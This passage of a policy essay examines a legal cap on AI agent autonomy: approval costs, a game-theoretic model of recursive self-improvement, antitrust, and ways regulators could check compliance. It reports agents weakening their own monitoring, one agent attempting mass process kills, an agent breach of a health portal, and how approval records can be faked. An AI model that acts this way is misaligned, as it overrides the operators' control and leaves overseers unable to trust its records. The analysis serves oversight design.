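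OpenAI took a similar path with Codex. 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), a Chinese history of the product, traces it from a command-line tool in April 2025 to a desktop app in February 2026 that lets one person manage several agents at once. An update in April 2026 let Codex operate other programs on the user's computer. By June, users were increasingly running several tasks in parallel, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Codex also has its own mode in which an automatic reviewer replaces the human one.

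Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets agents work on its research overnight. The agents try to raise its systems' test scores and return finished changes for engineers to review. One agent that started at 10 p.m. had three changes ready by morning. Adobe's engineers likewise receive finished changes to the company's price and promotion pages. Both companies have moved from approving every command to approving the final change, but they have not yet let agents merge their own work. A cap on autonomy would allow this way of working only if it required human review of the finished change rather than each command.

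### What an approval costs

Suppose an engineer costs a company $100 an hour and an agent uses $5 worth of tokens per task. Answering the agent's prompts takes the engineer half an hour, while reading only the finished change takes ten minutes.

| | Engineer answers every prompt | Engineer reviews the finished change | Nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's cost per task | $55 | About $22 | $5 |
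| Tasks per engineer in eight hours | 16 | 48 | No limit from staff time |
| Seller's revenue per engineer per day | $80 | $240 | Depends on the number of tasks |

Dropping the prompts cuts the buyer's cost by about 60% and triples the seller's revenue, if the buyer has 48 tasks worth doing. Cheaper models strengthen the effect. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic's customers paid 40% less per task with that model than with its predecessor. In the example, a cut of that size lowers the token cost to $3, but the half hour of supervision still costs $50.

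Dropping the last review is a different decision because mistakes then reach customers. If a faulty change costs $1,000 to fix, a ten-minute review at $100 an hour pays for itself as long as it prevents a failure in at least one task in 60. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so at some point the review costs more than it saves. Obeying a fixed cap therefore becomes more expensive with each new model, which is why buyers push past it, whatever level it is set at. Buyers also leave damage to anyone else out of this calculation, which is a reason to have a law.

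Anthropic found that customers using auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. This suggests that auto mode raises productivity, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because productive teams may have adopted the setting earlier, and a pull request can be trivial.

Anthropic also argues that removing the approvals makes people safer. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts turned off. Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers. Of these testers, 13.6% refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

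The testers had no code of their own to protect, so working programmers might do better. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

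These results count against a rule that requires approval of every command, and they fit what Yan and Wu and colleagues found about hurried approvals. They are much weaker evidence against requiring approval for a short list of important decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions, so people evidently do refuse when a request gives them something to judge. But if a statute required a natural person to approve each action, the classifier's approval would not count, and Claude Code's default setting would be illegal.

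### Revenue, users and computing power

Claude Code's annualized revenue, the current pace extended to a full year, was about $2.5 billion in February 2026 and over $14 billion in June, according to 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on whether Codex was overtaking Claude Code. Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of the year and five million in early June. By October, it had passed 40 million, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), on the Chinese news site Sina. The October figure includes a related agent for office work, so it overstates the growth in programming. Office workers already made up about a fifth of Codex's users in June, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers.

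Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's total revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 47% more than in the second quarter and about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates annualized revenue of $80 billion by the end of October. Yet the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it attributed mainly to computing power bought at short notice. Rijo (2026) puts spending on that computing power at $5 billion in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million.

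Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is around 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so the company needs its customers to use far more computing power than they do now. Agents that work overnight are an obvious way to increase use, because they run while programmers sleep. In the short run, the chip shortage makes this harder. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours and exposed several scaling problems.

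Competition still makes sellers encourage heavier use. Hours after OpenAI announced that Codex had passed seven million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, an account of that week for a Chinese financial news site. A seller that added approval prompts while its rival removed them would offer less work for the same subscription.

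### The goal of an automated researcher

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a goal of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that OpenAI might fail. The Associated Press reported that the company announced the intern in September 2026 and described it as a system for well-defined work. OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents, but Constantin (2026) cautions that the company supplied all the data behind that figure.

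Anthropic has not said how close it is to full automation, but it has told investors why it wants to get there. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", at the core of the business plan. By this account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it and will not slow down alone, although it called for a coordinated slowdown in June. Mowshowitz is a critic, and companies list business risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Even so, a cap on automated research would restrict work that Anthropic has told investors it needs to succeed.

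Shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to resist a cap. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance investors' financial interests with its stated purpose of responsible AI development. The founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust generally elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic's managers therefore have more legal room than most to accept a slower pace, but they fear losing customers to a company that does not slow down.

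### Conitzer's game

Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist, has analyzed the choice between starting and holding back when a rival has the same choice. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes two players, which could be companies or countries. Each can start recursive self-improvement or not. Starting brings the player who does it a benefit of 1. It also causes an expected damage of *r*, which both players suffer equally. If both start, the damage doubles. A player's payoffs are then:

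| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player starts | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Player holds back | −*r* | 0 |

Starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does, so each player starts if *r* is below 1 and holds back if it is above 1. When *r* is between one half and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma: both players start, although both would be better off if neither did. At *r* = 3/4, for example, each ends up with −1/2 instead of 0. At *r* = 1/4, both start and both gain. At *r* = 3/2, neither starts, because starting would harm a player more than it would benefit them.

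The result changes if a second attempt at self-improvement adds no risk, perhaps because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. If the rival has already started, the player suffers *r* anyway and may as well collect the benefit. With *r* = 3/2, it is stable for both players to hold back, but also for both to start. Conitzer compares this to two tenants of a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if the neighbor does it every evening, giving up one's own candles doesn't make the building safer. The tenants may have reached this point gradually, by lighting small candles for years until only large ones were for sale.

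A law would need to do something different in each case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise is not enough, because each side gains by breaking it. At *r* = 3/4, a penalty of more than 1/4 for starting would remove the gain. In the flammable house, no penalty is necessary, but each player has to trust the other. At *r* = 3/2, holding back is the better bet only if the player thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too, so inspections would do more good than fines.

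Conitzer's model leaves out the customers that a company might lose by holding back alone. Suppose this loss lowers its payoff by another 1. At *r* = 3/2, a company whose rival has started then gets −2 by starting and −2.5 by holding back, so it starts, even when the damage from both companies adds up. That resembles the position Mowshowitz finds in Anthropic's prospectus. The model also leaves out everyone who is not a player, although they would suffer the damage without having a choice.

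Nobody knows the value of *r*. People at a workshop Conitzer attended in October 2026 mostly thought it was far above 3/2, while a company that expects large benefits and small risks would be playing the game in which everyone gains. Conitzer thinks people do not yet understand the risks well enough to call self-improvement safe. He also admits that there may be no button to press, since companies automate their research bit by bit. But people could create a sharp decision by clearly defining a red line, which an autonomy cap would attempt to do.

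The same game applies to the United States and China. Congress could penalize American developers for starting, but not Chinese developers, so an American cap would protect Americans only if Chinese developers also held back. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt anyone could verify this. The idea has support in both countries, since Chinese scientists helped write the Beijing red line and the five-tier scheme came from a Chinese newspaper. But support from scientists and columnists does not commit developers to anything. In the flammable house, each government would want better evidence before it stopped.

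### The antitrust suit

Companies could be sued for agreeing to slow down together. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all such subscribers. They argue that a subscription is worth less if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they would under competition (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

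The plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, when employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), that statement acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories were describing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the plaintiffs treat their proposed solution as evidence of a conspiracy.

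Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Public statements of agreement also fall short of a contract, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a deal existed.

The plaintiffs in the suit object to a private arrangement between competitors, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A statutory autonomy cap would therefore avoid their complaint, while the same cap in a voluntary pact between laboratories might invite another suit.

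### What holds autonomy back

Large customers have been slower than individual programmers to give agents more autonomy. When Anthropic changed the default in August, it temporarily left its Enterprise plan and its cloud customers on the old one so that administrators could review the change. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for a whole organization. According to the Chinese history of Codex, buyers in heavily regulated industries want more reliability on complex tasks than agents yet offer. Cost also slows adoption. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that spending on agents can rise quickly and that some organizations have already pulled back.

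Accidents should have the same effect, though the evidence is mixed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard of security incidents approved actions more carelessly than those who had not. Companies have more reason than individual developers to react. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode's classifier stopped it. Anthropic rightly presents this as a success for auto mode, but it also shows how much a frontier developer could lose from a single unsupervised mistake. A company may respond by buying a better classifier instead of hiring more reviewers.

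Legal liability gives developers another reason for caution. Since California's SB 53 took effect, large developers have had to follow the safety policies they publish. Within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the activist group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its policy and could owe millions of dollars in fines. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay from an AI policy newsletter, takes no side on the allegation but uses it to argue for independent verification. An insurer could cover some of a lab's legal liability only if outside experts confirmed that the lab did what it claimed.

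The essay puts the average cost of a financial audit at under 0.1% of a public company's revenue. At that rate, verification would cost Anthropic less than $17 million for the third quarter, a small fraction of its spending on short-term computing. The essay's author has a small stake in a startup that works on AI insurance. Insurers could also require human approval of certain decisions as a condition of cover, but they price damage that somebody can prove and claim for. No policy could pay for the kind of catastrophe that worries supporters of the Beijing red line, so premiums would not reflect it.

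Some open-source projects, such as LLVM, refuse unattended contributions outright, but their volunteers earn nothing from the agents that write the code.

### A narrow cap or a broad one

A cap on all coding agents would provoke the widest opposition. It would affect tens of millions of weekly users, many of them office workers who have never written a program, and it could outlaw Claude Code's default setting. Companies such as Adobe and Nuro would lose a way of working they already depend on. Most of the people affected pose little risk of starting a runaway self-improvement loop and could reasonably object to being covered by the law.

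A cap on AI research inside frontier developers would not affect these customers or the revenue they bring in. It would have few opponents, but they would be highly motivated. Auto mode is already the default for all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. Developers also test new settings on their own staff before selling them, so a strict cap would delay products as well as research. If the law covered only the largest companies, they would object that it gave an advantage to Chinese developers and to smaller laboratories such as Recursive, a startup that Conitzer describes as devoted entirely to self-improvement.

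The narrow cap should face less resistance overall, because a legislator would have to persuade only a handful of companies instead of every business that writes software. Some of those companies may prefer a law that also binds their competitors. Anthropic has said it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma a player gains from a rule that stops both sides from defecting.

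Companies' resistance to a limit on autonomy would depend on the details. They would fight a rule requiring approval for each command, because it would reverse the way they now work. Requiring a person to approve large training runs would disrupt them little today, since OpenAI reports that people still decide what to scale, pause or deploy. The disruption will grow as developers approach their goal of an automated researcher, which is meant to take over more of those decisions. If OpenAI meets its target date of March 2028, a law delayed until then would require companies to restore approvals they have already invested in removing.

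## Whether regulators could observe an autonomy limit

A frontier developer could drop an approval step without changing anything that outsiders can see. Suppose the law requires a person to approve large training runs before they start, and an agent starts one on 20,000 chips without approval. The chips use as much electricity as they would if an engineer had reviewed the request, and nobody can tell from the finished model who started the run. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), inspectors can physically examine aircraft and nuclear enrichment plants, but companies train frontier models in data centers with little outside visibility.

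A regulator who suspected a breach would have to show that no person approved the action. If the cap covered only AI research, the regulator would also have to show that the work was AI research, and few kinds of evidence help show both.

| Evidence | Did a person supervise? | Was it AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and power use | No help | Only shows where large projects are possible |
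| Patterns of computing | No help | Separates large training runs from ordinary use, but not one agent's coding from another's |
| Agent logs and approval records | Yes, if complete and honest | Often, from the files the agent changed |
| Staff testimony | Yes, if somebody talks | Yes |
| Evaluators inside the company | Yes, for the work they examine | Usually |

### Chips, power and patterns of computing

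Chips are the easiest thing to count. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that the United States and China could learn how many AI chips exist by auditing the few companies that make them. They could then subtract the chips that known projects declare and search for the rest using satellite images and electricity data. This might uncover a hidden data center, but it would not help with the agent's training run, because that developer declared its 20,000 chips long ago.

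Counting also misses small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 AI chips, or around 10²¹ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, eight chips would finish that in about a day and a half. They draw under six kilowatts, less than many home chargers for electric cars. Scher, a researcher at MIRI, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Developers usually must test whether a method still works at a larger scale before using it in a frontier model, and those tests are easier to detect.

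An inspector inside a data center could also examine how the chips are used. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while ordinary use rises and falls with customers' requests. Software can sort jobs by power draw, memory traffic and the organization running them, much as cloud companies already detect unauthorized cryptocurrency mining. Scher warns that most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be harder to apply than a simple split between training and use.

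An autonomy cap is one of the harder limits for regulators to observe. When an agent rewrites a training program, the chips run a finished model that produces text, exactly as they do when an agent repairs an export button. Telling the two apart requires reading the text. Scher thinks automated classifiers could do this at known developers and pass only suspicious cases to people, though users and agents might disguise their work, and the developer would struggle to prove to inspectors that the classifier covered everything. Even a perfect classifier would only determine whether the work was AI research, not whether anyone had approved it. A job's start time wouldn't show that either, because engineers have long queued jobs to run overnight.

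### Logs and approval records

According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already log the jobs that run on their chips and record employees' screens and keystrokes. An inspector with permission to read these records could trace the run on 20,000 chips to the account that started it and check whether a person had approved it. The inspector could usually tell from the files an agent changed whether it was working on a website or a training program, but not in doubtful cases such as the numerical library.

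Records are only useful for the agents they cover. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a company can track agents on an employee's own machine only if the employee cooperates or the company audits or closely monitors the machine. Developers can also fail to monitor agents on their main systems. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. An inspector who relied on a company's logs would miss any agents the company had failed to monitor.

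Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so the logs must be stored where neither the agents nor their managers can change them. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, which would let an inspector detect any later change to an entry, but not whether the company had left something out.

### An inspection of 1,000 sessions

Suppose an inspector obtains the records of 1,000 sessions in which agents asked to merge changes into a developer's training code. Each record has the time of the request, the size of the change, the seconds that passed before an engineer decided, and the decision. The inspector sorts the sessions by the size of the change:

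| Changes | Sessions | Average size | Average time before decision | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 600 | 10 lines | 150 seconds | 18 |
| Medium | 300 | 200 lines | 45 seconds | 3 |
| Large | 100 | 1,500 lines | 30 seconds | 0 |

The company could truthfully announce that its engineers spend an average of 107 seconds on each request and refuse 2.1% of them, but the breakdown is much less reassuring. At a careful 300 lines an hour, reading ten lines takes two minutes, 200 lines 40 minutes and 1,500 lines five hours. The engineers probably read the small changes, but they cannot have read the large ones in 30 seconds. The large changes contain 150,000 of the 216,000 lines, or about 69%.

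The time stamps also show that one engineer's account approved 60 changes between 2 and 3 a.m. on a Sunday, at almost exactly one-minute intervals. The engineer might have been clearing a backlog from another time zone, or might have written a script to approve everything while they slept. The inspector could compare the times with the building's entry records or ask the engineer.

This company was careless and left its carelessness in the records. A company that expected the inspection could produce much better figures without reviewing anything more carefully:

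- **Seconds before approval.** An engineer who opens a request and goes to lunch appears to have studied it for 40 minutes, and a script can wait ten minutes before it clicks. The figure can also make a good reviewer look bad, because someone who spent the morning discussing a change with colleagues may approve it in 20 seconds.
- **Size of each change.** Agents can split 1,500 lines into 100 changes of 15 lines. If engineers approve each in 40 seconds, nothing stands out, though they have spent 67 minutes on five hours of reading.
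- **Refusal rate.** Engineers refuse less often when agents improve, and also when they themselves stop paying attention. A manager who wants a respectable rate can ask staff to refuse a few spelling mistakes.
- **Time stamps.** A company with staff on three continents can have an approver awake at any hour, whether or not that person understands the code.

The inspector also needs to check whether the count of 1,000 sessions is right, and can do so by counting the merged changes in the shared code's own history. If there were 1,100, about 100 were merged without an approval record. Comparing the cluster's job list with the approvals for training runs would similarly reveal runs without approval, and is probably the best check to do first.

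Bodkin and colleagues found the same problem with averages on a large scale in public code. They examined tens of thousands of changes per quarter from 224 organizations that build AI software in the open. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers were writing fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, and only 36% as many on changes with traceable AI use. For accounts that submitted 300 or more changes in a quarter, the review rate fell below 30%. Some of the drop in comments may be harmless, since contributors now submit far more lines, many of which may need no comment. Frontier developers' private code could also differ. But a regulator who tracked only whether a review had taken place would have seen no change in the largest group, the changes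 without detectable AI use. Bodkin and colleagues warn that stable figures are not evidence that people understand the code.

They would therefore have auditors choose a piece of work, study it and call in its contributors at short notice for questioning. The meeting would last perhaps ninety minutes and resemble the oral examination of a thesis. The contributors would have to explain the design, the code and the decisions without help from AI, but not why the model behaves as it does. If nobody could explain an important part, releases that depend on the work would stop until somebody could. This is close to the LLVM project's rule that contributors must be able to answer questions about their code (see "When human approval is meaningful"), except that an outsider asks the questions.

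The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a share *f* of all work would fail an audit, *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For at least a 90% chance of finding one, regulators need nine audits at a failure rate of 25%, 22 at 10%, and 45 at 5%. As with sampled code reviews, a single hidden case would probably go undetected. If one of the 1,000 sessions belonged to a secret loop that ran without people, 22 audits would have a 2.2% chance of finding it.

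Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, over about three months. That is a small burden for a frontier developer, but nobody has yet run the pilot. Contributors could also rehearse for audits. Short notice makes that harder, and rehearsing would at least give engineers a reason to read their own code.

### Staff testimony and whistleblowers

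An employee may immediately know things that an inspector would need weeks to work out, such as whether a colleague's approvals are genuine or what a strange project is for. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money the commission collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. This would cost little, but a skilled violator could easily get around it.

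AI laboratory staff already speak publicly about laboratory practices. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. Bodkin and colleagues quote another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Neither statement is evidence of a breach, since no law yet requires anyone to look at the code. Under an autonomy cap, an inspector could use Selsam's statement to decide where to start.

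Automation reduces the number of people who could report an illegal project. If each person who knows about the project has a 2% chance per year of reporting it, a team of 100 has an 87% chance of producing a whistleblower within a year, while five people running the same project with 1,000 agents have about a 10% chance. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, similarly argues that rules for researchers would become far less effective if AI systems did the research. Whistleblowing is therefore least likely in the case that most worries supporters of a cap, where AI systems improve AI with almost no human involvement.

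### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works on site can combine all of this evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier developer would give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the arrangement, which Nolan (2026) described as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

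Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Within a week, the companies received a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton that set out conditions for embedding evaluators. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) called the letter detailed and demanding.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, which also tests AI models for dangerous behavior. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026) made a similar criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. In late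 November, its chief executive asked legislators to make such evaluators one of five elements of a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Whether evaluators could check an autonomy cap depends on whether they have full or limited access. An evaluator who can read any log and question any engineer could examine the run on 20,000 chips the next morning. One who sees only the projects on an agreed list could examine the run only if it was listed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

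Whole-Lab Inspection, a proposal from AI Frontiers, would give the widest access. Inspectors from the United States and China would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. They could use AI systems to search this material for violations, then question staff about the findings. They could also check the jobs that use the most computing power, limit how long agents work by themselves, and stop agents from starting training runs. This is the fullest published proposal for observing an autonomy limit, and it needs no new technology.

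Its weakness is political, because each country would have to let its rival read its companies' secrets. A commentary in AI Frontiers replies that spies and departing employees already carry those secrets across the Pacific. That may be true of many research ideas, but a government could accept some theft and still refuse to give its rival access to them. The commentary also calls monitoring for forbidden research largely trivial, which is plausible for large training runs but much too optimistic for eight-chip experiments.

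### What METR's reviews found

METR has come closer to this kind of inspection than any other outside group. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it assessed the dangers of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' cooperation. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, using material the company had not published. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. METR then updated its review to take account of changes Anthropic planned to make.

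In October 2026 METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, which covered whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version gave METR the impression that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. METR also doubted that its own methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator who relied on published reports would therefore have overestimated how closely Anthropic watched its agents. METR's more accurate picture depended on what Anthropic was willing to share, and Anthropic chose what to redact.

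Government inspectors have a different problem with independence. The American testing center for AI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company's connections there might affect how strictly it is inspected. A commentary in Fortune (2026) favors the proposed FRONTIER Act partly because it would create a market for outside experts who check developers' safety frameworks. These experts would presumably be less exposed to political pressure, but developers who could choose their own checkers would have a reason to choose lenient ones.

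### Reports of incidents

Governments can also learn about unsupervised agents when something goes wrong, if the company tells them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If an intrusion into a government's own system goes unreported for about three months, that government can hardly expect to hear promptly about an agent that skipped an approval and harmed nobody.

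The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". But the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property or the environment. An agent could run a frontier developer's experiments for a month without approval and cause none of these harms.

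The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the market. One of its recitals, which help courts interpret the text, excludes models used only internally if they are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model that only does research. The AI Office could reply that research on the next product is essential to that product. No court has settled the question.

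A reporting duty suited to an autonomy cap would require the developer to report any listed action that an agent took without a person's approval, whether or not it did damage. Companies would find some of these cases late or not at all, so the inspector would still have to compare the job list with the approvals. Arrangements between governments are at an earlier stage. Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

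### Verification between rival states

Countries that distrust each other would prefer evidence that does not depend on the other side's honesty or on letting in its inspectors. Hardware verification is meant to provide this. Inspectors would first locate a country's AI chips, and then devices or software at each data center would confirm what the chips were computing, ideally without exposing the model or the data. A treaty could, for example, allow chips to run finished models but not to train new ones.

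Much of this does not work yet. Scher, who uses MIRI's draft treaty as his test case, writes that checking how chips are used would first need significant research. Methods for proving which data went into a model are not ready for use. There is also no robust way to restrict chips to approved models, and the closest precedent, copy protection on films and music, has a poor record. AI Frontiers accepts that a government determined to cheat could fake the chips' workloads, extract secret keys from the hardware or alter its memory with a laser. It therefore recommends human inspectors and notes that Russian and American officers counted each other's nuclear warheads by hand.

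Formal agreements may not be enough to get such inspectors on site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but according to Scher, no member has ever done so.

Even flawless hardware verification would confirm only what the chips computed. It could show that the 20,000 chips trained a certain model from the 3rd to the 30th of the month, but not that an engineer had read the plan first. Hardware verification therefore suits rules about computation and dates much better than rules about people. Anthropic's latest proposal is partly a rule about dates. Parekh (2026) reports in an AI newsletter that the company now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. To check this, an inspector would need to know when the model was ready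 and when it first worked on its successor. Companies could dispute when a model was ready, since it exists in many unfinished versions, but that question is narrower than whether somebody's approval was meaningful.

### A few developers and millions of users

The methods that work well all depend on having few places to inspect. A country might have five or ten frontier developers. If each needed 22 audits a quarter, auditing ten developers would take about 10,000 hours a quarter, the work of about 20 people. Each developer has a central code repository and a scheduler that assigns chips, so an inspector can check one record against another. Large projects also need more chips than a team can hide from its own company, which Bodkin and colleagues regard as a strong safeguard against secret projects within a developer.

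Ordinary users offer none of these advantages. Nobody can station an evaluator with each of Codex's 40 million weekly users. Only the company that supplies the model sees all their requests. It knows whether a user has switched off approvals, and it could scan the requests for AI research as it already scans them for other forbidden uses. But Anthropic has had trouble linking its business customers' separate requests into runs, and a customer's own software may ask a person for approval without the supplier seeing it.

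Scanning is less reliable when violations are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of those 40 million users, or 4,000 people, runs forbidden AI research without supervision. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would report 3,600 violators and about 400,000 innocent users, so fewer than one report in 100 would be correct. Officials would have to read a lot of private work to check the reports, and Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for surveillance or political repression.

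Even the supplier can't observe some users, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers inside it, and run it on their own computer. AutoResearch runs on a single chip and requires no permission. Scher estimates that only some tens of thousands of people currently have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could watch them individually, though few democracies would want to. Watching them would become less effective as models acquire the same skills.

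Inspectors would be more likely to notice small discoveries once a developer used them in a large model. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of big training runs for undeclared methods. They could then ask who had approved each one, which would help them check compliance with a rule that people must approve outside work before it enters such a model (see "Which work counts as AI self-improvement"). The review would not reveal a method that a secret data center discovered and used only for itself.

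## Whether regulators could enforce an autonomy limit

Finding an unapproved training run helps a regulator only if a law forbids the run. California already regulates cars by their level of autonomy. Anyone may drive a car that helps with the steering, but a company needs a permit to test one that drives itself. Tesla's history with that boundary is the closest precedent for an autonomy cap on AI.

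### The line between level 2 and level 3

SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for vehicles, published its scale of driving automation in January 2014. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later adapted the scale for AI agents. The table also shows what regulators do at each level.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | California testing permit | Federal crash reports |
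|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives | No | None |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road | No | None |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road all the time | No | Serious crashes |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Takes over when the system signals | Yes | Serious and minor crashes |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions, with no human backup | Rides as a passenger | Yes | Serious and minor crashes |
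| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides as a passenger | Yes | Serious and minor crashes |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) calls the levels "technical rather than legal", but regulators have since written them into their rules.

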